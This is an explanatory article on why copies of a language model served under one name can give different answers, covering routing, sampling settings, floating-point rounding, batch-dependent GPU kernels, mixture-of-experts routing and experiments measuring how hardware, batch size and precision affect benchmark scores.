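# Why copies of a language model served under one name can behave differently

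## How one model name is served by many copies

A large language model is a program that continues text by scoring every possible next piece, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the weights, and companies offer the trained model under a name such as Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2. An operator loads the weights onto many groups of chips, often in several data centres, and each group answers requests on its own. A served copy is one of these running instances, with its own weights file, software, settings and chips. When someone asks Claude or Kimi a question, one of these copies answers, and the user normally can't tell which.

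### From request to answer

A request arrives at an endpoint, an address at which a provider offers a named model. The request contains the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation, some settings, and usually a system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer places before the conversation. Software called a router then selects which copy of the model answers. The choice can depend on the length of the context (all the text available to the model when it answers) as well as on which copies are free. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering report on faults in its Claude models, describes separate pools of servers for requests with short and long contexts. Anthropic's routing is also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tend to go to the server that handled the first one.

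The copy then turns the conversation into a single string, using a prompt template that marks where the system prompt ends, where the user's turn begins and where the model should start writing. The model was trained on one particular format, so a copy with the wrong template gives it text in an unfamiliar format even though the user typed the same words. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and replaces each token with a number.

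A server processes requests in groups, called batches, because the chips that run these models, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD and Google's TPUs, would be mostly idle if they handled one request at a time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) credits an earlier system, Orca, with scheduling this work by iteration, so that a server can admit new requests and release finished ones after each token instead of waiting for the whole batch to finish. The batch grows and shrinks with traffic, and users don't control it.

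The batch then passes through the weights in a long series of matrix multiplications and related operations. For each operation, the chip runs a kernel, a small program written or tuned for that type of chip. A large model does not fit on one chip, so Anthropic partitions its models across tens of chips or more, which exchange partial results during each pass. The first pass processes the whole prompt, and the server stores intermediate results so that later passes can process one new token at a time without redoing the earlier ones.

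Each pass ends with a logit for every token in the vocabulary: a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. To turn scores into probabilities, the server applies the softmax formula,

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T),

where z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that comes with the request or from the server's defaults. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

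| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3.0 | 70.5% | 87.9% | 54.7% |
| Sydney | 2.0 | 25.9% | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| Melbourne | 0.0 | 3.5% | 0.2% | 12.2% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so serving software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. At any other temperature, the server draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

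Most servers can trim the list of tokens before drawing one. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, Melbourne drops out and the other two rise to 73.1% and 26.9%. Top-p keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At T = 1 and p = 0.9, Melbourne drops out again because Canberra and Sydney together reach about 96.5%. All three tokens would stay at p = 0.99 or 0.999, the values Anthropic gives as typical for Claude.

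The weights file doesn't specify whether a server applies the temperature before or after trimming unlikely tokens. Suppose T = 2 and p = 0.9. If a server applies the temperature first, Canberra and Sydney add up to only 87.8%, so it keeps Melbourne, a wrong answer, with a 12.2% chance. A server with the same weights and logits that trims at T = 1 and applies the temperature afterwards removes Melbourne before sampling, so it never gives that answer.

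The server adds the drawn token to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit. Meanwhile, the software converts the tokens back into characters and sends them to the user. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token early on can lead to a different answer.

### Why operators run many copies on several kinds of chip

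A single copy can handle only a limited number of requests at once, and a popular model gets far more. Extra copies add capacity, shorten the distance to users in other regions and keep the service running when a machine fails. One type of chip would be enough for all of this. Operators mix types for commercial and practical reasons, and Anthropic has publicly given more of these reasons than most operators have.

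In the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it deploys Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs to get the capacity and geographic spread it needs. When it announced a purchase of TPU capacity in April 2026, it added that it can match each workload to the chip that suits it best and that customers gain resilience (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that by October it also used AMD GPUs, and that a "proprietary orchestration layer" allocates work among the four chip families, which lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. Cost is a serious motive at this scale, since Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

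According to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, the filing describes the whole capacity as "a single, fungible pool". That description suits an investor, who can treat units of computing as interchangeable, but it does not establish that they compute the same numbers. It also does not specify how finely the software allocates work. The software may assign whole services, rather than individual requests, to a type of chip.

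Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have custom chips for answering requests, and OpenAI plans one, according to *Beyond Nvidia* (Kumari, 2026). Kumari gives cost, electricity and control over supply as the reasons.

Every new type of chip needs its own kernels, so copies of a model on different types of chip run different software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* reports that Anthropic told investors its model Claude Mythos Preview had ported or written almost all the kernels for AMD's MI355X chip in about three days, work that used to take six to twelve months. The claim covers only prompt processing for one model, and Anthropic was selling shares when it made the claim. If it holds more widely, operators will be able to put models on unfamiliar hardware far more often, and each time they will have to check a new set of kernels against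 the old ones.

Anthropic says it holds its implementations to "strict equivalence standards" and aims to give users responses of the same quality on every platform. The postmortem gives no numerical tolerance. Equal quality is also a looser requirement than equal output, since two equally good answers can have hardly any sentences in common.

Models with published weights can also have copies at many companies, because anyone with enough hardware can run them. Li and colleagues studied 29 providers in the last quarter of 2025 and found 24 that offered at least one DeepSeek model. Each of these providers chooses its own chips, software and settings, but they all list a given model under much the same name.

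### Three meanings of "the same model"

An operator who says that two copies run the same model may mean that they have the same weights file, carry out the same computation, or produce the same distribution of outputs.

The same weights file is the easiest of these to define, because anyone with access to two files can check whether they are identical. A customer has no such access, and the model's name is a poor substitute. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on further training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend chips, sets a rule for its own systems that a served model name, IP address and port identify only the entry point, not the version behind it. Several versions can run under one endpoint name, so the engineers keep the authoritative record of identity in a manifest in the same directory as the weights. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish a checkpoint (the exact released weights),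 a variant (a named edition, such as one tuned for instructions) and a family, and they observe that many public catalogues conflate the three.

Two copies with identical weights may not run the same computation, which requires them to produce exactly the same logits from the same tokens. Their logits can differ because a chip rounds after each operation and different kernels add the same numbers in different orders. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, demonstrates this with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The company gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. At that setting the model always picks the most likely token, so a fixed computation would have produced the same text every time, but the runs produced 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for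 the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they began to differ on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City".

The weights never changed during the test. The experimenters traced the differing answers to batch size, which varies with server load and changes the order in which ordinary kernels add numbers. When they substituted kernels that keep the order fixed at any batch size, all thousand answers were identical, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. The 80 distinct texts came from one prompt and one model, and another prompt might yield two or several hundred. Two served copies with the same weights can therefore answer the same question in different words at temperature zero if one is busy and the other is quiet.

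The sense of "the same model" closest to what users care about is that the copies have the same distribution of outputs. This means that, for any given input and settings, each possible answer is equally likely on both copies. This can be true for practical purposes even when the copies' computations differ. For example, if one copy gives two competing tokens logits of 2.500 and 2.501, rounding on another copy might reverse their order. At temperature 1, each token still has a chance of almost exactly one half on both copies, and no realistic number of trials would reveal the difference. With greedy decoding (temperature zero), the copies choose different tokens every time, because each always picks the token with the higher logit. Tests that use greedy decoding are therefore very sensitive to tiny numerical differences, so they can exaggerate how much those differences matter to someone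 who uses the model at an ordinary temperature.

An outsider can test whether two endpoints have the same distribution of answers by collecting many answers from each. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that the outputs of providers serving the same nominal model differ enough to identify the provider by comparison with known samples. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from one-word answers, found 22 endpoints that differed from other providers of the same model. Of these, 18 still resembled the advertised model more than any other on file. An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 more closely resembled the earlier Kimi K2. Such findings show that distributions differ but not why, because a changed weights file, a coarser number format and a faulty template can all shift the answers.

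### Why two answers differ

When two people ask the same model the same question and get different answers, the most common explanation is random sampling. In the three-token example at T = 1, two identical copies would produce different tokens in about 43% of paired trials, and one of them would output Sydney, which is wrong, about a quarter of the time. A single bad answer from one copy and a good one from another are therefore very weak evidence that the copies themselves differ.

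Replies to the same question can also differ because the earlier conversation or the system prompt differs. Along with the question, the model receives any earlier turns, attached files and instructions from the application's developer. A change in any of these changes the tokens, and therefore the logits, even on a copy that is working correctly. The user often cannot see the system prompt. Random sampling can add to the difference, because once it produces two different first replies, each later reply is based on a different conversation.

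Differences in output that don't come from chance or context come from differences between copies. Another copy would have assigned the same tokens different probabilities or made a different greedy choice. Chance and context affect the output of any sound model, so only differences between copies are relevant to whether one name covers several behaviours.

Some differences are hard to assign to either the request or the copy. The system prompt is part of the request, but the template that wraps it is part of the copy, so a wrong template counts as a difference between copies even though it changes the model's input. Batch size also belongs to the serving side, even though it can make the same copy answer the same request differently an hour later. With sticky routing, a fault in one copy can look exactly like an effect of the wording, because the faulty copy handles every message in one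 conversation, which goes badly, while another conversation on the same subject goes well on a different copy.

In principle, differences caused by the serving side are simple to isolate. Sending the same sequence of tokens each time rules out the conversation as a cause, and setting the temperature to zero rules out random sampling, so any remaining difference comes from the serving side. Thinking Machines' experiment worked this way. Ordinary users can seldom repeat it because they can't see the full sequence of tokens or which copy received it.

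Researchers who compare providers have begun to record details that a model name omits. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, defines an endpoint by its provider, model, product tier, numerical precision, decoding settings and region. Li and colleagues include the time of measurement, since a provider can change what it runs from week to week. Both definitions describe the service from the customer's side of the router, so they omit the chip type and batch size, which a fuller list has to include.

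| Where copies can differ | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | *Forty Questions* matched an endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 to the earlier Kimi K2. |
| Number format | A compiler at Anthropic raised some operations from a 16-bit format (BF16) to a 32-bit one (FP32) and left others as they were. |
| Kernels and batch | Thinking Machines got 80 texts from 1,000 greedy runs, and a single text after changing the kernels. |
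| Chip | A bad setting on TPU servers at Anthropic put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. |
| Token selection | A fast approximation of top-k at Anthropic sometimes dropped the likeliest token. |
| Template and settings | *Token Arena* found that the usable context of one model can differ threefold between endpoints. |
| Router | A routing error at Anthropic sent some short requests to servers configured for very long contexts. |

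## Arithmetic: why identical weights give different numbers

When a chip rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits, so it can store 1000 and 1010 but nothing in between, and it has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1004 again, which it also rounds to 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

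Chips do the same thing in binary. They use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change the total. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals. All of these were within 10^-16 of zero because the test used a very precise format. Language models mostly run in coarser formats, whose neighbouring values are much further apart.

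| Format | Stored bits of precision | Gap between neighbouring values from 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000095 |

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total of exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

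Kernels reduce the effect of addition order by keeping running totals in FP32 even when the inputs are in BF16. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2025) describes this as common practice. Adding the same numbers in two different orders then gives totals that differ only in the last few bits, and rounding to BF16 usually removes the difference. Occasionally the two totals fall on either side of a rounding boundary, and the rounded results differ by a full BF16 step. A model computes so many sums for each token that this happens somewhere in nearly every forward pass.

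### Why the order changes with the batch

A GPU has many processors, here called cores, that work at the same time. A kernel is fast only if it keeps most of them busy, so how it divides the work depends on how much work there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores, where each request contributes one row. If there is one row, the kernel splits it, so one core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the two sums. If there are four rows, the kernel can keep both cores busy without splitting any, so each core adds whole rows from left to right.

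When the three-digit machine adds the row 1000, 4, 4, 4 for a request on its own, it computes 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. When the same request is in a batch of four, the result is 1000.

The same thing happens in matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a model's computing time. Each number in the output is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The usual method cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core, which does all of that tile's sums. In an example from Thinking Machines, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers is cut into tiles of 128 by 128, which makes 64 tiles, too few to occupy all the cores of a modern GPU. To use the idle cores, a kernel can divide each sum among several of them and combine the partial sums afterwards, a method called split-K. A larger batch produces a larger output with more tiles, so splitting is no longer worthwhile and the order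 of addition changes.

Batch size also affects which hardware instructions a kernel uses. GPUs have circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, that multiply whole tiles in one instruction. An instruction built for a tile 256 long wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so the software switches to one built for a smaller tile. Different instructions can add their products in different orders internally. According to Thinking Machines, the fastest kernels for a single request usually don't use tensor cores.

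Attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier text, adds another sum whose length grows with the conversation. For each new token, the kernel computes a weighted sum over the results the server has stored for all earlier tokens. If the conversation is long and the batch is small, the kernel splits the stored context among different cores. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of GPU code written by AI agents, includes a few lines of such a kernel. These lines are enough to work out what happens to a request whose stored context fills 64 pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) when every other request in the batch is equally long.

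| Requests in the batch | Parts the context is divided into | Pages in each part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 or 8 |
| 32 | 3 | 21 or 22 |
| 128 | 1 | 64 |

The code also uses the average length of the conversations in the batch. If the other seven requests in a batch of eight have only 16 pages each, the code divides the 64-page context into five parts instead of nine. The lengths of other people's conversations can therefore change the rounding in a user's own, even when the number of requests stays the same.

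Batch invariance rules out all of these differences. Bao and colleagues define a kernel as batch-invariant if a given input produces exactly the same bits regardless of the batch's size, its other contents or the input's position in it. They examined 83 published agent-written kernels to which the property could apply and confirmed violations in 19. A kernel can pass the usual correctness tests without being batch-invariant, because those tests allow a small numerical error. The 19 cases come from benchmark collections rather than working services, but the finding matters more as operators let models write kernels for new chips.

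### Server load or thread timing

Before September 2025, many people attributed varying answers at temperature zero to the timing of threads, the small tasks that a GPU runs in parallel. In this view, threads finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive, so the rounding differs from run to run. Yuan and colleagues take this view, writing that thread scheduling determines the order of the terms in a sum.

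In a Thinking Machines post, Horace He argues that this is the wrong cause for language models. His simplest evidence is a test in which a GPU multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices a thousand times, using floating-point numbers and thousands of parallel threads. Every result was identical to the last bit. A second test changed only the batch. It multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference was that large because the test added products as large as a million, which mostly cancelled out. More importantly, the difference was the same each time the script ran.

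Cores finish in an unpredictable order, but this affects the total only if the kernel uses an atomic add, an instruction that lets each core add its result to a shared number as soon as it finishes. A kernel can instead store the partial sums and add them in a fixed order at the end. Thinking Machines says that the forward pass, the computation that produces an answer, normally contains no atomic adds. Gond, Kamath and colleagues say the same of the kernels they examined in *LLM-42* (2026).

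A server that receives exactly the same batches will produce exactly the same answers. A user still sees variation because they control only one request in the batch. Other people's traffic determines the batch size, which determines the order in which numbers are added and therefore how the results are rounded. Thinking Machines expects servers that use CPUs or TPUs instead of GPUs to vary for the same reason.

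The best evidence for this explanation is the Feynman experiment, where batch-invariant kernels made every answer identical. If thread timing had contributed much, some variation should have remained. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, picks a kernel based on the dimensions of the problem, using unpublished rules. Yang and colleagues inferred the order in which the library adds numbers and wrote their own kernels that matched its results bit for bit on three types of GPU, except in cases affected by a bug they found in the library. They could not have done this if the order depended on which thread finished first.

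Yuan and colleagues' measurements aren't evidence that thread timing is the cause either, because their experiments varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, each of which changes the order of addition by itself.

The older explanation is right that rounding is the underlying cause and that atomic adds make a kernel's output unpredictable even when its input is the same. Atomic adds are still common in training, where the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, often uses them in attention. Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek removed them from the training of its V4 model by giving each core its own storage and adding the stored totals in a fixed order. Zhang and colleagues, writing after Thinking Machines, still list split-K as a case where thread scheduling changes the order. This is true only when split-K combines its partial sums with atomic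 adds instead of in a fixed order. An operator can check which method a server uses by running an identical batch twice.

### Chip type, number of chips and expert routing

Batch size, one cause of rounding differences, can change from minute to minute on a single copy. Other causes come from the copy's hardware and configuration and last until those change.

Two copies can run the same program in the same order on different chips and get different numbers, because types of chip differ in how they add numbers within a single instruction. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, built software models of the matrix circuits in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and refined them until they matched the real chips on ten million random inputs. With FP16 inputs, the V100 adds four products to the running total before it rounds, and the A100 adds eight. A sum of 4,096 products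 is therefore rounded 1,024 times on a V100 and 512 times on an A100. The chips also differ in how many extra bits they keep while they line the numbers up for addition. No common standard governs these choices. Chip designers don't follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, because it would require extra circuitry that they judge unnecessary for AI.

The number of chips that share a model also affects the result. In tensor parallelism, the usual way to spread a model over the chips in one machine, each chip holds a slice of every large matrix. For some matrices, each chip computes its own part of the output, and the order of addition does not change. For others, each chip computes part of every sum, and the chips then add their partial results together. A sum of eight products is split into two groups of four on two chips, but into four groups of two on four chips.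 Zhang and colleagues show that batch-invariant kernels do not remove this difference, because they fix the order of addition within each chip but not how the sum is divided among chips. Giving each chip a different set of layers instead does not affect the result, because each sum is still computed on one chip.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large one. Most layers in such a model contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a small scoring step rates the experts, and the model uses only the few with the highest scores. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training language models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one system and to experts 2 and 8 in another with the same weights. If experts 7 and 8 have almost equal scores, an error in the last bit determines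 which of them processes the token, and their outputs may be quite different.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one software system, then passed the same tokens through another. About 10% of the expert selections differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When the researchers forced the second system to use the first one's selections, the gap between the two systems' output probabilities fell by half, to about the level they found in a model without experts. This is strong evidence that expert selection caused the extra gap. The 10% and 94% rates are probably too high for ordinary copies, because the study compared a training system with a serving system, and these differ more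 than two copies running the same serving software would.

The output of a mixture-of-experts model can also depend on the batch for a reason unrelated to rounding. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may process at once. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) explains that tokens from different requests then share a limited number of places, so whether a token gets its preferred expert depends on the other tokens processed with it. This happens only on servers that enforce such a limit, but exact arithmetic would not prevent it.

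### How a small error changes a token

Neighbouring BF16 values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so if a server stores its logits in BF16, a logit in that range can't change by less than 0.0625. At temperature 1, the softmax formula makes the odds between two tokens equal to e raised to the difference between their logits. Raising one token's logit by one step therefore multiplies its odds against the other by e^0.0625, or about 1.064. If both tokens started at 50%, they would move to 51.6% and 48.4%.

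Yuan and colleagues report a case in which two greedy runs of a model in BF16 chose different words. In one run the leading candidates were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In the other they were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The logit of "know" was therefore higher than that of "have" by ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, in the first run, and the two logits were almost equal in the second. The probabilities of the other listed tokens barely changed relative to "have", so nearly all of the difference came from a fall of 0.125 in the logit of "know". That is two BF16 steps for a logit between 8 and 16, or one step for a logit between 16 and 32, so the figures fit a rounding error at or near the smallest the format allows.

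Most tokens are in no such danger. With greedy decoding, an error changes the choice only if it exceeds the gap between the two highest logits, and usually one token is far ahead. But an answer has many tokens, and one change is enough. If each token has a probability p of flipping, the chance that two runs have separated somewhere within n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this probability is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. It is about 10% for a 100-token answer and over 99% for a 5,000-token chain of reasoning.

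The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that every token is equally at risk. In practice, the risk is concentrated at near-ties, such as the two ways of naming Feynman's birthplace. A more accurate formula gives each token its own probability p and multiplies the (1 − p) terms together. Longer answers are still more likely to differ under this formula, because they contain more near-ties.

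Once the runs have separated, rounding contributes little to the difference between them, because the two copies are continuing different texts and would produce different next tokens even with exact arithmetic. Gond and colleagues found that in most pairs of answers, the second mismatch came almost immediately after the first. The amount of text that differs is therefore a poor measure of the size of the error that started it.

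### How much sampled text can change

At ordinary temperatures, a server picks tokens at random, so two answers will differ even without rounding differences. Rounding matters here only if it changes how likely each answer is. Reversing one near-tie, like the logits of 2.500 and 2.501 in the earlier example, barely changes those probabilities, but small changes can add up over a long answer.

If rounding moves each logit by at most d, up or down, and the temperature is 1, a token's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2d). The numerator of the softmax formula changes by a factor of at most e^d. So does each term in the denominator, and therefore their sum. In the worst case, the numerator and denominator move in opposite directions, and the two factors multiply to e^(2d).

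The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For a text of n tokens, the factor is therefore at most

e^(2d) × e^(2d) × … = e^(2nd).

With d = 0.001 and n = 100, this limit is e^0.2, or about 1.22. It also applies to the total probability of any set of texts up to that length, because it applies to each text in the set. Rounding of that size therefore cannot make a rare failure common. If one answer in 10,000 from a reference copy is harmful, a copy whose logits are all within 0.001 of the reference gives a harmful answer at most 1.22 times in 10,000.

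With d = 0.0625, a single BF16 step, the factor for 100 tokens is e^12.5, or about 268,000. That limit excludes almost nothing, since it would allow an answer's probability to rise from one in a million to more than one in four.

This worst case may not occur in practice, because it requires every error to favour the same text, token after token. If the log of each chosen token's probability moved by 0.0625 in a random direction, the errors would mostly cancel. The typical total over 100 tokens would be 0.0625 × √100 = 0.625, which changes the probability of the text by a factor of about 1.9. If the same errors all went in one direction, they would add up to 6.25, a factor of about 520. So a faulty kernel that consistently favours some tokens can do far more harm than random rounding of the same size. Only measurement can show which case a given pair of copies resembles.

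The formula also depends on the server's settings. At temperature T, d/T replaces d, so low temperatures magnify the effect, and at temperature zero there is no limit. The formula can also fail when the server trims the list of tokens, because a tiny error can move a token at the top-p cut-off from impossible to possible. In a mixture-of-experts model, a change of expert can make d much larger than one rounding step.

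### Fixing the order of addition

Rounding does not affect repeatability if every copy rounds in the same way. Thinking Machines therefore proposes making every kernel add numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch. Only three operations in the forward pass need this change, because the others process each number separately.

Normalisation rescales each token's list of numbers using the sum of their squares. A batch-invariant kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core, even if there are too few tokens to keep every core busy. For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to use the same kernel, tile size and hardware instruction for every batch, and never to split the sums.

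Attention is harder because it sums over stored context as well as new text, and the server may process a token alone or with many others. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens are stored when 48 new ones arrive. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens had arrived together, it would need four. To get the same blocks in both cases, the server writes the new tokens into storage before attention begins.

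Long conversations also make it too slow to leave the sum undivided, so the kernel has to split it in a way that never varies. Using the same number of parts each time isn't enough, because the divisions still move with the length of the context. With four parts and a context of 1,000 tokens, the divisions fall after tokens 250, 500 and 750. If the server processes the same 1,000 tokens as the first half of a 2,000-token prompt, they fall after tokens 500, 1,000 and 1,500. Token 1,000 draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so its sum now has two parts of 500 instead of four of 250, and the rounding can differ.

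Fixing the size of the parts solves this. If each part holds 256 tokens, the divisions always fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768. The sum for token 1,000 has three parts of 256 and one of 232, whether the server processes that token alone or in the middle of a longer prompt. More text only adds parts at the end.

Other methods achieve the same result. Zhao and colleagues observe that most ordinary kernels treat every position in a batch alike as long as the batch's shape stays the same. Their system therefore processes each prompt alone, then adds dummy requests to keep the batch the same size while the model generates the answers. It still needs special handling for split attention and for communication between chips. Gond and colleagues let the server run normally, then recompute the tokens in groups of a fixed size and discard any that don't match. For models spread over several chips,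 Zhang and colleagues arrange the additions as a fixed tree of pairs. The total is the same whether one chip computes the whole tree or two chips compute half each and then combine their results. All these methods slow the model somewhat, which is why operators don't use them everywhere.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) objects to making determinism the goal, arguing that a language model represents a range of possible answers and that testing a single fixed answer hides rare dangerous ones. This is a good argument against judging a model by greedy decoding alone. It has less force against batch-invariant kernels, which keep the probabilities the same across batch sizes but still let the server sample from them at random. An operator can still collect a thousand different answers to one prompt, without batch size affecting the variation.

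*DiFR* (2025), a study of how to check a provider's computations, notes that batch-invariant kernels give exact repeats only while the model, the software and the device stay the same, and real services often mix several kinds of GPU. A fixed order of addition also doesn't make the arithmetic more accurate. On the three-digit machine, a kernel that always adds from left to right returns 1000 for the row 1000, 4, 4, 4 in every batch, although the exact sum is 1012.

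## Experiments that change only the hardware, batch or precision

Rounding could in theory affect a model's answers very little or a great deal, so researchers have to measure its effect. The simplest way is to give one model the same questions several times and change only how the server runs it. Yuan and colleagues did this in 2025 with four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer more directly.

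The researchers tested each model on AIME'24 (problems from an American school mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. They ran every test on all 12 combinations of GPU type (Nvidia L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They used greedy decoding throughout and repeated the experiment in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Within each number format, the weights and prompts stayed the same, so any difference between configurations came from how the server did the arithmetic.

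The table gives the standard deviation of the 12 scores, which is roughly their typical distance from the average, in percentage points.

| Test and number format | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 1.92 | 1.71 | 4.60 | 9.15 |
| AIME'24 in FP16 | 1.30 | 0 | 6.00 | 5.74 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
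| MATH500 in BF16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

On the programming tests, the standard deviations ranged from 0.40 to 2.31 points in BF16 and never exceeded 0.78 in FP32.

The study's best-known result is the 9.15 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.33 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The study also gives this model's separate scores on the A100s, which convert to the following numbers of problems solved.

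| Configuration | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two A100s, BF16 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Four A100s, BF16 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| Two or four A100s, FP32 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

If each configuration had instead made a fresh random attempt at the 30 problems, with an even chance of solving each, the scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. Real problems differ in difficulty, which would lower this figure, and 12 runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Still, the comparison suggests that changing the configuration affected this model's score about as much as drawing new random answers would have.

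The model performed about as well in BF16 as in FP32. On the A100s, it solved an average of 13.7 AIME'24 problems in BF16 and 13 in FP32, and averaged 86.7% and 86.8% on MATH500. Someone who tested two served copies once each on AIME'24 could see one solve 11 problems and the other 16, and wrongly conclude that the first had damaged weights.

### Texts change far more than scores

The wording of the answers varied much more than the scores. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave at least two different texts for 99.6% of the MATH500 problems, and the texts first differed around token 65 on average. In FP16, the texts differed for 86% of the problems, with the first difference around token 395. In FP32, the share was 5.8% according to the study's full table, although its main text gives 2.2%. Even in BF16, the scores had a standard deviation of only about one point. Many of the changes are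 harmless, such as "that" in place of "the", and different working can still lead to the right answer.

Answer length was less stable. For the same model on AIME'24, the standard deviation of the length, calculated for each problem and then averaged, was 9,190 tokens in BF16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was 211 tokens in BF16. Reasoning models write more, so they reach more near-ties like the one between "know" and "have". Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens in these models often have almost the same probability. Length matters to customers who pay by the token, even when the final answer is right.

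Each of the three server settings can change the result by itself. In the A100 scores above, increasing the batch size from 16 to 32 on two GPUs lowered the score by three problems, and increasing the number of GPUs from two to four at batch size 32 raised it by three. The scores didn't change in a consistent direction, so the researchers also measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied before the outputs diverged. On MATH500 with A100s, the standard deviation of that probability was 0.39 percentage points in BF16 and 0.055 in FP16, about seven times smaller. FP16 has steps eight times finer than BF16, so this ratio is close to what rounding error should produce. The variation also nearly disappeared in FP32, and together these results are strong evidence that rounding caused it.

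The largest of these models has 8 billion weights, and the researchers warn that models above 70 billion may behave differently. In the Richard Feynman test by Thinking Machines, a model with 235 billion weights also varied, producing 80 different texts in 1,000 runs. The most common text appeared only 78 times. At the first point where the answers diverged, only 8 differed from the rest, so most of the 80 texts must have come from later near-ties.

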